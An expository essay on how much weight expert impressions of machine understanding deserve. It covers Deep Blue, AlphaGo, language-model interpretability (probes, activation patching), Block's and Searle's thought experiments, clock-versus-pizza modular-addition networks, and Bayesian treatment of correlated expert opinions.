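# How much expert impressions of machine understanding are worth as evidence

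## Background: the machines, the experts and the ways of looking inside

People who watch a capable machine often form a view of what lies behind its performance, and experts' views carry the most weight. In 1997, some moves by IBM's chess computer Deep Blue shocked Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. In 2016, Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, called the program AlphaGo creative after seeing a single move. Researchers in AI, linguistics and philosophy now make similar judgements about language models, the programs behind chatbots. Some believe the models understand what they write, while others believe they cannot.

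An expert impression is a conclusion that an expert draws, from watching or using a system, about what produced its output. Inspection means looking directly at what produced the output, in logs, in code or in the internal activity of a network. Suppose a grandmaster sees a program make a quiet move when it could have won a pawn, and go on to win the game. The grandmaster reports that the program understood the position. How much should this report change what a listener who plays no chess believes about how the program chose the move?

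Two machines can produce the same output in different ways. One pocket calculator might add two numbers digit by digit while another looks up the answer in a stored table, and nobody could tell which was which from the display as long as the table covered those numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, that two AI models with identical inputs and outputs may also compute in radically different ways. One may use features that hold up in new situations, while the other uses shortcuts that fail there. Checking an impression by looking inside is easier for some machines than for others.

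### Deep Blue: search with a hand-built evaluation function

Deep Blue lost a match to Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in 1997 by 3.5 points to 2.5. It chose its moves mainly by tree search. From the current position, it ran through possible moves, the opponent's replies, the answers to those replies and so on, in a branching tree. An evaluation function, a rule for scoring positions, gave a number to each position at the ends of the branches. The program then worked back from the ends, assuming the best play it could find for both sides, and picked the move that led to the best score.

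In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe the chess machine they built. The 1997 version had 480 special chess chips and examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches. In three minutes it covered every sequence of moves to a depth of about twelve plies (a ply is one move by one side), and it followed forcing lines to an estimated 40 plies in some positions.

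The evaluation function was essentially a sum. The chips recognised about 8,000 patterns, each with a value, and added up the values of those present. To score rooks, for example, the chip went through the board one file, or column of squares, at a time. For each side it registered whether an enemy pawn stood on the file, whether a friendly pawn did, what blocked the way, how many rooks had a clear path and how close the file lay to the centre. It then looked up the value of that combination in a table and added it to the score. A pawn with a chance of capturing an enemy pawn counted as only half blocking the file, so a rook behind it earned about half the value of an unblocked file. Campbell and colleagues created and tuned the large majority of these patterns and values by hand, with some help from automated tools.

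An inspector can therefore read Deep Blue's chess knowledge rule by rule, and can see in its logs what it did in a given game. IBM released the complete logs in 2000, according to *Komodo 8*, by the chess writer Albert Silver (2014). The entry for Deep Blue's tenth move in the first game of 1997 is typical. At depths of five to eight plies, the leading move was an advance of the king's pawn. At nine plies, a small move by an edge pawn overtook it. The search ran out of time at eleven plies, after 170 seconds, with the edge-pawn move still in front. The entry gives that move a score of four hundredths of a pawn and lists the moves most likely to follow.

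The score in the logs is a total, so tracing it to particular features takes further work. Rerunning a search also might not reproduce it, because small differences in timing changed which processor did which job. Campbell and colleagues mention that this made the system harder to debug.

### AlphaGo: neural networks with search

Go is poorly suited to this approach. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, report that a Go position has roughly 250 legal moves, against 35 in chess, and that a game lasts roughly 150 moves, against 80. An evaluation function was also hard to write by hand. Go players talk of light and heavy shapes and of *aji*, or latent possibility, and Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* points out that such notions are hard to code.

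AlphaGo, which Silver and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, kept the tree search but replaced the hand-written rules with neural networks. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple arithmetic, and an automatic training procedure sets the weights used in that arithmetic. AlphaGo's policy network takes in a board position and assigns each possible move a probability. After the team trained it on 30 million positions from human games, it predicted the human player's move 57 per cent of the time. The team then improved a copy by having it play earlier versions of itself. The value network takes in a position and outputs a single number that estimates who will win. It learned from another 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the improved policy network had played against itself.

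The search combines the networks by running many simulated continuations. At each step a simulation follows the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The bonus steers early simulations towards moves that the policy network rates as likely, and it shrinks each time a move is tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick play-out to the end of the game. After the last simulation it plays the move it has tried most often. The program aims to win, regardless of the margin. In Scientific American's example, AlphaGo would choose a 90 per cent chance of winning by two stones over an 85 per cent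 chance of winning by fifty.

Much of this produces numbers that people can read. For one position from an informal game against Fan Hui, the European champion, Silver and colleagues print the value network's estimates for the possible next positions, the policy network's probabilities, the share of simulations that went to each move, and the sequence of moves that the search visited most. Fan Hui played a different reply from the one in that sequence, and said afterwards that he preferred the program's.

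These numbers do not explain why the policy network gave a move the probability it did. The network computes that probability through thirteen layers of unlabelled numerical activity, which account for a good deal of the playing strength. Without any search, the self-trained policy network won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. AlphaZero and MuZero, two of the successors that Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* lists, also combine a legible search with an unlabelled network.

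### Language models

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, usually with further training to answer questions and carry out tasks. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how one runs. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words ("Colosseum" takes four in one of Meta's Llama models), and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network revises these lists, and each position in the text can draw on the lists at earlier positions but not later ones. The last layer's list yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A chat window hides this repetition by presenting the reply as a finished block.

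This basic design produces no tree of continuations that an engineer could print out. Some models write out reasoning before they answer, which gives a reader more evidence, but that text is also output, produced by the same process as the answer. Whoever runs the model can read its program code, but this reveals little, because the code specifies only the arithmetic and what the model has learned is in the weights. Barez and colleagues state the general difficulty: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

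### Probes and activation patching

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally. Its practitioners have a great advantage over brain scientists because they can record and change any number in the network. The difficult part is finding out what the numbers stand for, and two techniques for doing this come up often in arguments about machine understanding.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a given fact from a network's internal activity. For example, to find out whether a Go network registers that a group of stones is one move from capture, a researcher could run the network on thousands of positions, save the activity at one layer, label each position "in danger" or "safe", and train the probe to predict the label from the activity. If the probe then does well on new positions, the activity at that layer contains the information.

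A probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe finds, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this as a main limitation of the method. The probe is trained separately from the network, so it may find a fact that plays no part in the network's output. A powerful probe may also memorise its examples. One safeguard Belinkov describes is to train the same probe on scrambled labels. If it does almost as well, this suggests that its original success came from the probe's own learning rather than from information in the network.

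Activation patching tests whether a network uses particular information to produce its output. Researchers replace part of the network's activity on one input with its activity on another and see whether the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher saves the model's activity on the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one piece of activity with the saved version. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that piece carries information about which landmark the prompt names, and the answer depends on it. Lincroft and colleagues report an actual result with the Eiffel Tower in place of the Louvre, where copying the activity from a single layer at the word "Tower" was enough to change "Rome" to "Paris".

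Patching detects only the parts of a model that respond to differences between the two prompts. It misses the parts that register that the sentence is in English, or that it concerns a location, because both prompts share those properties. Restoring a lost answer shows that the patched activity was sufficient for it, while breaking a correct answer shows that the activity was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. Networks also contain backup components that take over when a patch disables the usual ones, so an important component can look less important than it is. In one study, the backups made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

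Both techniques need access to the network's internal activity, and patching also needs the ability to change it. Barez and colleagues note that people who can only give a model inputs and see its outputs often have neither. They add that analyzing internal activity is slow and expensive, and that it may find one route to an answer and miss others.

### Four kinds of expert

The word "expert" covers four kinds of skill in these debates: in the task, in building the machine, in studying mind or language, and in interpretability. One person may have several. Demis Hassabis, who headed the AlphaGo team, had been a chess prodigy and a neuroscientist. But people acquire each skill in a different way, and each skill gives them access to different facts.

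Chess grandmasters and Go professionals are experts at playing their games. Long practice has taught them which moves are strong, which are unusual and what each does to a position, and they describe all this in words that come from games between people. In the first game of 1997, Deep Blue pushed a pawn in front of its own king, and the grandmaster John Nunn wrote that the computer "desperately seeks to disturb White's plan". The log for that move, which Albert Silver prints beside the comment, contains a continuation and a score within a quarter of a pawn of equality. Nunn's remark may still be good chess commentary, because it describes the move's role in the game. Playing chess well does not require knowing how a search arrives at a move.

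Engineers know the parts of the machine but often aren't especially good at the task. Campbell and colleagues hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who had beaten a smaller version of Deep Blue 2–0. He wrote most of its library of opening moves, and his test games exposed weaknesses that the team addressed with new evaluation features. Builders of neural networks know the architecture and the training but may know little beyond that. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better when its search used the policy network that had learned from human games than when it used the stronger, self-trained one. They wrote that this was "presumably" because humans pick a more varied set of promising moves.

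Philosophers, psychologists and linguists have thought harder than most engineers about what understanding and meaning are, but how a language model works is a separate subject. Lincroft and colleagues illustrated this in a workshop where they taught an interpretability technique to thirteen philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. Nine of the ten who completed the exercise found something potentially interesting in the model's intermediate layers. But participants had trouble turning single observations into general experiments, and were confused that the model makes a prediction at every position in the text, not only at the end. These were beginners using a tool made for researchers, so we can't generalize from them to scholars who have since studied how the models work.

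Interpretability specialists know how to run a probe or a patch and what conclusions the result supports. People can build models without learning this. Lincroft and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning practitioners trusted tools that explain individual predictions too much and used them in ways the methods did not support. The specialists also depend on other experts, because a probe can find only a property that someone has thought to label, and choosing the right property for a Go network takes someone who knows Go. Specialists form impressions too, and according to Barez and colleagues, the field often accepts a method because its results look plausible, without testing it rigorously.

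## What is claimed when a machine is said to understand

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can put a glass bottle full of water in the freezer, and it warns her that the bottle will crack. She says, "It understands freezing." She could mean at least five different things, and looking inside the machine would show whether some of them are true, but not others.

### Five claims

She may mean only that the chatbot performs well and would do equally well on questions about milk, plastic tubs or water pipes in January. Asking it more questions can settle this claim without anyone looking inside it, provided the questions vary enough. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, describe a language model called BERT that scored almost as well as people on a test of reasoning about arguments. In one item, the argument was that felons should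 be allowed to vote, because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The model had to choose whether the statement that car theft is a felony, or the statement that it is not, fitted the argument. Researchers then discovered that words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice. When they rewrote the test to remove this clue, BERT did little better than guessing.

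A stronger claim is that the chatbot has mechanistic understanding, meaning that something inside it represents the fact that water expands as it freezes, and that the warning depends on this representation. Researchers can test this claim directly by inspecting the chatbot's internal activity. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses what researchers must show before they can say that internal activity represents something. Its main example is a pattern in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that researchers linked to the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern appeared when a text in any of several languages mentioned the bridge, and also in response to pictures. It reached its highest levels only for that bridge, so it did not just stand for bridges or landmarks in general. The pattern could also change what the model wrote. When researchers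 forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the bridge.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model uses the pattern to produce its output. The experiment does not fully establish this, because it shows what the pattern can do at a strength it never normally reaches. To show that ordinary answers about the bridge rely on the pattern, researchers would also need to suppress it and find that those answers get worse.

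Mechanistic understanding can also vary from task to task. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a single model may contain memorised passages, crude word statistics and compact general rules side by side. A chatbot could represent the fact that water expands when it freezes and still answer a question about frozen beer from a memorised sentence.

The woman may instead mean that the chatbot reaches its warning as a person would. Mitchell and Krakauer describe human understanding as resting on concepts, which they take to be compact mental models of cause and effect. Testing her claim requires inspecting the machine and also knowing how people understand, which is a question for psychology and neuroscience, where researchers still disagree about what concepts are. Inspection can therefore refute a claim of human likeness more easily than confirm it. For example, Deep Blue's search speed shows that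 it did not play chess as a grandmaster does, because no grandmaster searches nearly that fast.

She might also mean that the chatbot's word "ice" is connected to actual ice. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of the word "tickle", which people connect to a sensation but a model trained on text can connect only to other words. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue on related grounds that a model cannot learn meaning from text alone. An inspector can find out whether the same internal activity responds to the word "ice" and to a photograph of ice. Whether that connection is enough depends on what meaning is, which an inspector cannot settle by measuring the network.

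Finally, she may mean that the chatbot consciously grasps why the bottle cracks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts a thought experiment by Leibniz that suggests why inspecting the chatbot would not show whether it does. Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor who walked in would see parts pushing against one another, but nothing that explained a perception. A visitor to an enlarged brain would do no better, so failing to find experience inside a machine is not evidence that it has none. Inspection cannot settle the matter without an accepted theory of which physical processes produce experience, and no such theory exists.

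### Block's lookup-table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that performs perfectly without anything that deserves to be called thought. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, rather than being clever. The view grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

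People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. In principle, a vast team could list all those in which one party's lines make sense throughout. Block suggests that the team might write these lines as his Aunt Bertha would say them. A machine then stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that open with that sentence, picks one at random and types its next line. When the judge responds, the machine finds the conversations that open with all three lines so far, and continues in the same way.

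Block imagines a machine that has a sensible reply to anything a judge can type within an hour. He thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. If he is right, sensible conversation is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block roughly estimates that if there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is, so a merely conceivable machine is enough to refute them.

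This reply succeeds against a definition, but the objection still matters when judging a real machine. A machine that converses well for an hour on any subject can't be looking up whole conversations, which is the crudest explanation of its performance, but other unimpressive explanations remain. Block suggests combining a smaller table with tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning them into questions. He thinks this combination might converse as well as most people would in a long and boring test.

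Block's opponents could amend their definition so that sensible conversation counts as intelligent only if the machine avoids an explosion in the number of possibilities it must search. But Block points out that this would set a condition on the machine's inner workings, which is what he wanted them to accept.

Another objection to Block is that he has changed the meaning of "intelligent", since people normally judge intelligence by what someone can do. Block answers with the story of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, taking Black against one and White against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. People think Jones is a genius until they learn his method, which he found in a comic book. They then change their minds about him without changing what they mean by "genius". The story also bears on Kasparov's 1996 question of whether intelligence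 depends on who makes the move, because a grandmaster chose every move Jones plays.

None of this requires an intelligent machine to work as people do. Block imagines Martians who trade with humans, write for human journals and make films that humans enjoy, but whose psychology turns out to work on quite different principles. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He counts the lookup machine as unintelligent because its processing is too simple, although he admits he cannot say exactly what richer processing would consist of.

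Mechanistic understanding offers part of an answer. Suppose the museum in Aunt Bertha's town closes. If a system represents whether the museum is open and uses that representation whenever it is relevant, one internal change will correct its advice about Sunday outings, school trips and where to meet a friend. The lookup machine's programmers would have to rewrite every conversation that the closure affects. An inspector could tell the two systems apart by changing one entry and seeing how far the effects spread.

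### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) argues more broadly against the claim that a computer can understand simply by running the right program. John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, called this claim strong AI. He had in mind programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. When people are asked whether the man ate the hamburger, they say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's programs could also give answers of this kind.

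Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside think of what they pass in as stories and questions. They think of what he passes out as answers, and find these as good as a native speaker's. But he doesn't understand a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a summary of the argument that comes to this:

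1. If strong AI is true, there is a program that would give an understanding of Chinese to anything that ran it.
2. Searle could run that program and still not understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The rules can be as sophisticated as anyone likes. Searle considers a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain, and imagines carrying it out by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes. He says that neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. This program is too complex for Block's objection to the lookup machine to apply.

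The most common response, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Cole and Block both replied that this would be more like having two minds in one head. Cole asks what would happen if someone wrote, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not give Searle's height or his breakfast, or draw on his memories and opinions, so if anyone understood the questions, it would be someone other than him.

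Cole's point exposes a gap in the argument, because the man's ignorance of Chinese does not establish whether anything in the room understands it. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that carrying out the steps could create an understanding that has no effect on the consciousness of the person doing it.

Supporters of the robot reply concede that a computer shut in a room could not know what a hamburger is. They would give it cameras, wheels and arms so that it could learn about hamburgers as a child does. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a camera and some of those he hands out move an arm, but he doesn't know this and understands only the rules. Searle again assumes that any understanding would have to be his, so Cole's objection applies here too.

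Other critics point out that people know only from behaviour that anyone else understands Chinese. Searle replies that he is asking what understanding is, not how people detect it. He concedes, however, that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, people would find it irresistible to credit it with a mind, as long as they knew nothing more about it. They would give up this belief, he says, once they learned that a formal program produced the behaviour.

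On this view, an impression is some evidence of understanding until inspection finds another explanation. But for Searle, the fact that a program is running is explanation enough, and nothing else an inspector found would change his verdict. His later statements of the argument are explicitly about consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who separate understanding from consciousness could accept that a program produces understanding without consciousness.

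An inspector could still examine the rules in the room to see whether they include a way of recording who ate what, which later answers depend on, or just pair each question with a stock reply. Only the first set of rules would give the room a mechanistic understanding of the hamburger story, whatever the man experienced while following them.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

Researchers can also check whether real machines that behave the same way work differently inside. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The networks worked with 59 numbers, but the methods are easier to follow with twelve.

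In the clock method, each number is a direction, with 30 degrees for every hour. Ten is at 300 degrees and three is at 90. Together they make 390 degrees, which is a full turn plus 30, so the answer is 1. A network stores each direction as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle. Ten becomes (0.5, −0.87) and three becomes (0, 1). To add the angles, it has to multiply coordinates:

cos(300° + 90°) = (0.5 × 0) − (−0.87 × 1) = 0.87

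sin(300° + 90°) = (−0.87 × 0) + (0.5 × 1) = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, the position of 1.

The pizza method starts from the same two points but averages them. The midpoint between ten and three is (0.25, 0.07), which is inside the circle in the direction of 15 degrees. Six and seven also add up to 1, and their midpoint is in the opposite direction, at 195 degrees. The midpoint of every pair that adds up to 1 lies on the same line through the centre, and each other answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the pair of opposite pizza slices in which the midpoint falls. This requires averages and absolute values, which the network's ordinary layers compute more easily than products.

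The method breaks down for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The pairs one and seven and two and eight both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. Zhong and colleagues found that networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a difficult pair on one circle is easier on another. A network that they had classified as a pizza got 33 per cent of the sums right when they cut it down to one circle, and 91 per cent with three. A network that they had classified as a clock got every sum right with three circles. Both networks were perfect when left intact.

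Nobody could have told these two networks apart by their answers, because both methods work on new sums. Answers can still rule out some mechanisms, since a network that had only stored its training examples would fail on sums that weren't among them.

Zhong and colleagues distinguished the pizza method from the clock method partly by the scores a network gives all the possible answers before it picks one. In the pizza method, the score for the right answer contains an extra factor, |cos((α − β)/2)|, where α and β are the angles of the two inputs, so the score drops towards zero as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. When the team isolated single circles in the supposed pizza network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, against 75 per cent for the clock formula.

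Later work disputes the classification. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, analysed whole groups of neurons together in hundreds of newly trained networks and in the two original ones. They found the same disc of averaged points in the supposed clock as in the pizza, and conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also reports one abstract procedure in both networks, though the details differ. The procedure is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders.

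The two networks are therefore no longer a clean example of different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a clearer contrast in another design, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of adding their representations together. Its first layer arranges the inputs in a ring doughnut shape, while the other designs produce a disc. But the disc is a flattened version of the doughnut, so the team treats both as variants of one method. Whether two machines work the same way can depend on how much detail the person comparing them cares about.

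The dispute also shows that specialists with full access to a single-layer network can disagree about its exact algorithm. They agree more generally that these networks represent the numbers as points on circles and use those points to find the sum. That is enough for mechanistic understanding of modular addition.

### Several modes of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that AI may have produced new modes of understanding. They ask whether it still makes sense to call a language model's methods shortcuts if it solves problems by exploiting correlations on a scale no person could manage. They also mention AlphaZero and the protein-structure program AlphaFold, which seem to bring an "alien" form of intuition to their subjects. They expect large statistical models to do best on problems with extensive recorded knowledge, and people to do best where knowledge is limited and causal mechanisms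 are strong.

An obvious objection is that this changes the question. Searle had already answered critics who said that understanding comes in many kinds and degrees. He agreed, but said this had nothing to do with his point. He understood English well, French less well, German less still and Chinese not at all, and his adding machine understood nothing. Widening the word to cover a machine does not show that the machine has what people doubted it had. If every process that gives good answers is a mode of understanding, then so is looking up stored conversations, as Block's machine does.

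The proposal can meet this objection if its supporters say what each mode of understanding consists of, and Mitchell and Krakauer do call for methods that would reveal the mechanisms. But supporters cannot change what they mean by "understand" partway through the argument. If someone claims that a program sees a position as a grandmaster does, and then learns from its logs that it doesn't, they cannot defend that claim by adding that the program understands in its own way.

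Of the five senses of "understanding", inspecting the machine can most directly check an expert's impression of mechanistic understanding. Performance can be checked by running more tests, without inspecting the machine. From here on, "understanding" means mechanistic understanding.

A claim that a machine understands something must name the fact that the machine is supposed to represent. "Deep Blue understands chess" is too vague to check. "Deep Blue registers whether a pawn blocks a rook's file, and uses this in choosing its move" can be checked against the machine's published design, which confirms it. Refuting a claim about a neural network is harder, because a probe may miss a fact that the network stores in an unexpected form. The best way to refute such a claim is to identify what produced the output instead.

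## What makes an impression evidence

Suppose a grandmaster watches an unfamiliar chess program give up a pawn for no obvious reason and win the game twenty moves later. She says the program looks ahead, meaning it represents future moves and uses them to choose its current one. It might instead rely on heuristics, which are rules of thumb for choosing a move directly from features of the current position. Nobody has looked inside the program yet.

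### Impressions, arguments, measurements and inspections

Her remark is an impression, because she formed it by watching the program play. She could also argue that the sacrifice pays off only after one particular sequence of eight moves, and that no heuristic would recommend it, so the program must have worked the sequence out. Other people can examine the premises of this argument. An engineer who has built a heuristic program that makes the same sacrifice can refute the second one.

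She could also report a measured result. She might give the program a hundred positions in which the natural move falls into a trap four moves later, and find that it avoids 93 of the traps. Anyone can repeat this test, and the result would count for as much if an unknown amateur had run it. Or she could give a report of inspection, saying she read in the program's log that the program had listed the whole winning sequence before it gave up the pawn. This bears directly on her claim, although she might have misread the log.

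A famous player may offer all four in one interview, and her fame matters most when judging the impression. Her argument is as good as its premises, whoever makes it. The impression has no premises to examine, so a listener needs to know whether someone with her experience can tell a program that looks ahead from one that doesn't.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how laypeople can judge people who know more than they do. He imagines sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. It is reasonable to believe the speaker until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. The grandmaster sees the program's moves but has to infer the process she is describing. Her inference is worth something only if the play that impresses her comes more often from programs that look ahead than from programs that don't.

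### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the listener's odds that the claim is true before hearing the impression, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the impression if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

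The following numbers are invented. The listener starts out 20 per cent confident that the program looks ahead, which gives prior odds of 0.25. Programs that look ahead impress grandmasters 90 per cent of the time, and programs that don't impress them 60 per cent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The posterior odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, which is a probability of 0.375/1.375, or about 27 per cent. The listener's confidence rises by only about seven percentage points because the grandmaster would probably have been impressed even if the program didn't look ahead.

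The answer changes a great deal if programs without look-ahead seldom impress anyone:

| How often a program without look-ahead impresses grandmasters | Likelihood ratio | Listener's belief after one impression |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 20% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 30% | 3 | 43% |
| 10% | 9 | 69% |

The third row has the same numbers as a medical example in *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016), where a test comes back positive for 90 per cent of sick patients and 30 per cent of healthy ones. The prior also matters. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022), one person in 200 has a condition, and a positive test has a likelihood ratio of about 50. Someone who tests positive still has only a 20 per cent chance of having the condition, because it is so rare.

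Experts usually know the first of the two percentages better than the second. To estimate how often programs without look-ahead would impress her, the grandmaster would need to have watched many strong programs that she knew lacked it. The strength of her feeling about the sacrifice doesn't help her estimate this percentage. If every strong program she has seen looked ahead, she has no such cases to draw on, and a new kind of program could raise the percentage without her noticing.

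In the same invented figures, she is unimpressed 10 per cent of the time when the program looks ahead and 40 per cent of the time when it doesn't, a ratio of 0.25. If she were unimpressed, the listener's belief that the program looks ahead would fall from 20 per cent to about 6, a bigger change than her praise would cause.

However, journalists seldom report that an expert was unimpressed. Suppose a journalist asks twenty grandmasters about the program and quotes one who is impressed. Even if a program without look-ahead has only a 10 per cent chance of impressing each grandmaster, and they react independently, it has an 88 per cent chance of impressing at least one. A reader who knows how the journalist found the quotation should barely change their mind.

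### When five experts agree

The ratios for several impressions can be multiplied only if the impressions are independent once the truth of the claim is fixed. Among programs that look ahead, learning that one grandmaster was impressed must not make it any more likely that the next one will be, and the same must hold among programs that don't. If five grandmasters are impressed, each impression has a ratio of 1.5, and this condition holds, the combined ratio is about 7.6, which would raise the listener's belief from 20 per cent to about 65.

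Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show what a second opinion adds. Let H be the claim, X the first expert's belief in it and Y the second expert's belief in it. The likelihood ratio for both beliefs together is:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The last bracket is the second expert's contribution. If the second expert is a disciple who believes whatever the first one does, both probabilities in that bracket are 1 and the disciple adds nothing. The same is true of someone who follows the first expert only 80 per cent of the time, or 40 per cent, if they are just as likely to follow when the first expert is wrong as when the first expert is right.

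Experts' impressions can also be dependent when the experts haven't talked to one another, because they may all react to the same cue, a feature of the output that triggers their judgement. If all five grandmasters are reacting to the pawn sacrifice, and it would strike any grandmaster the same way, the other four impressions can be predicted from the first. Hearing them should then leave the listener's belief at 27 per cent.

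Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, gives an example in which millions of people tell a chicken's sex by its strut and one woman, Dawn, tells it by head movements. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody misapplies either. When a chicken walks past, the millions judge it to be male and Dawn judges it to be female. Barnett argues that an onlooker should think the two answers equally likely, since one method has failed and there is no reason to think it was Dawn's. He proposes asking whether the onlooker could have predicted the agreement. Anyone who knew the millions' method could have predicted that they would agree with each other, so their judgments together count as only one.

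Most real experts are neither copies of one another nor fully independent. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, model an expert's opinion as a weighted average of several cues plus random error. Two experts' opinions become more alike when the cues tend to point the same way, and when both experts give the cues similar weights, as people with the same training often do. Broomell and Budescu take a formula for the effect of this from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. If J experts all correlate with one another to the degree ρ, they are worth as much as this number of independent experts:

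J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In one study that Broomell and Budescu describe, thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising sales from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.6, so according to the formula the thirteen were equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters. Adding more forecasters at that correlation could not have raised the total above 1.7. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar effect among language models acting as judges. Nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent judges.

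The formula is for numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to impressions. A raw correlation can also exaggerate the problem, because good experts agree partly by being right. Barnett points out that two students who each answer five questions in six correctly must agree at least two-thirds of the time. The harm comes from shared errors. If the two students work independently, an answer they share is about 96 per cent likely to be right, against 83 per cent for an answer from one of them. If one copies the other, the likelihood stays at 83 per cent. If they had the same teacher, who explained some topics badly, the likelihood is somewhere in between.

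If experts have different weaknesses and so rarely make the same mistake, their agreement can be even stronger evidence than agreement between independent experts. A grandmaster and an engineer agreeing that a program looks ahead may therefore be better evidence than two grandmasters agreeing.

Some philosophers think Goldman's account gives followers' opinions too little weight. In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and that his proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey, whose argument Barnett discusses, points out that someone may check an answer, or the reliability of its source, before adopting it. Barnett agrees that such a person adds evidence if they might have ended up disagreeing. For example, a second grandmaster might hear the first one's impression, go through the game looking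 for a simpler explanation of the sacrifice, and find none. This adds more evidence than if the second grandmaster had only been impressed by the same move.

### What an impression adds after inspection

Suppose the program's developers publish code and logs that show how it chose the sacrifice. The listener can inspect these to find out whether the program looks ahead, and no longer needs the grandmaster's impression. Philosophers say the inspection screens off the impression.

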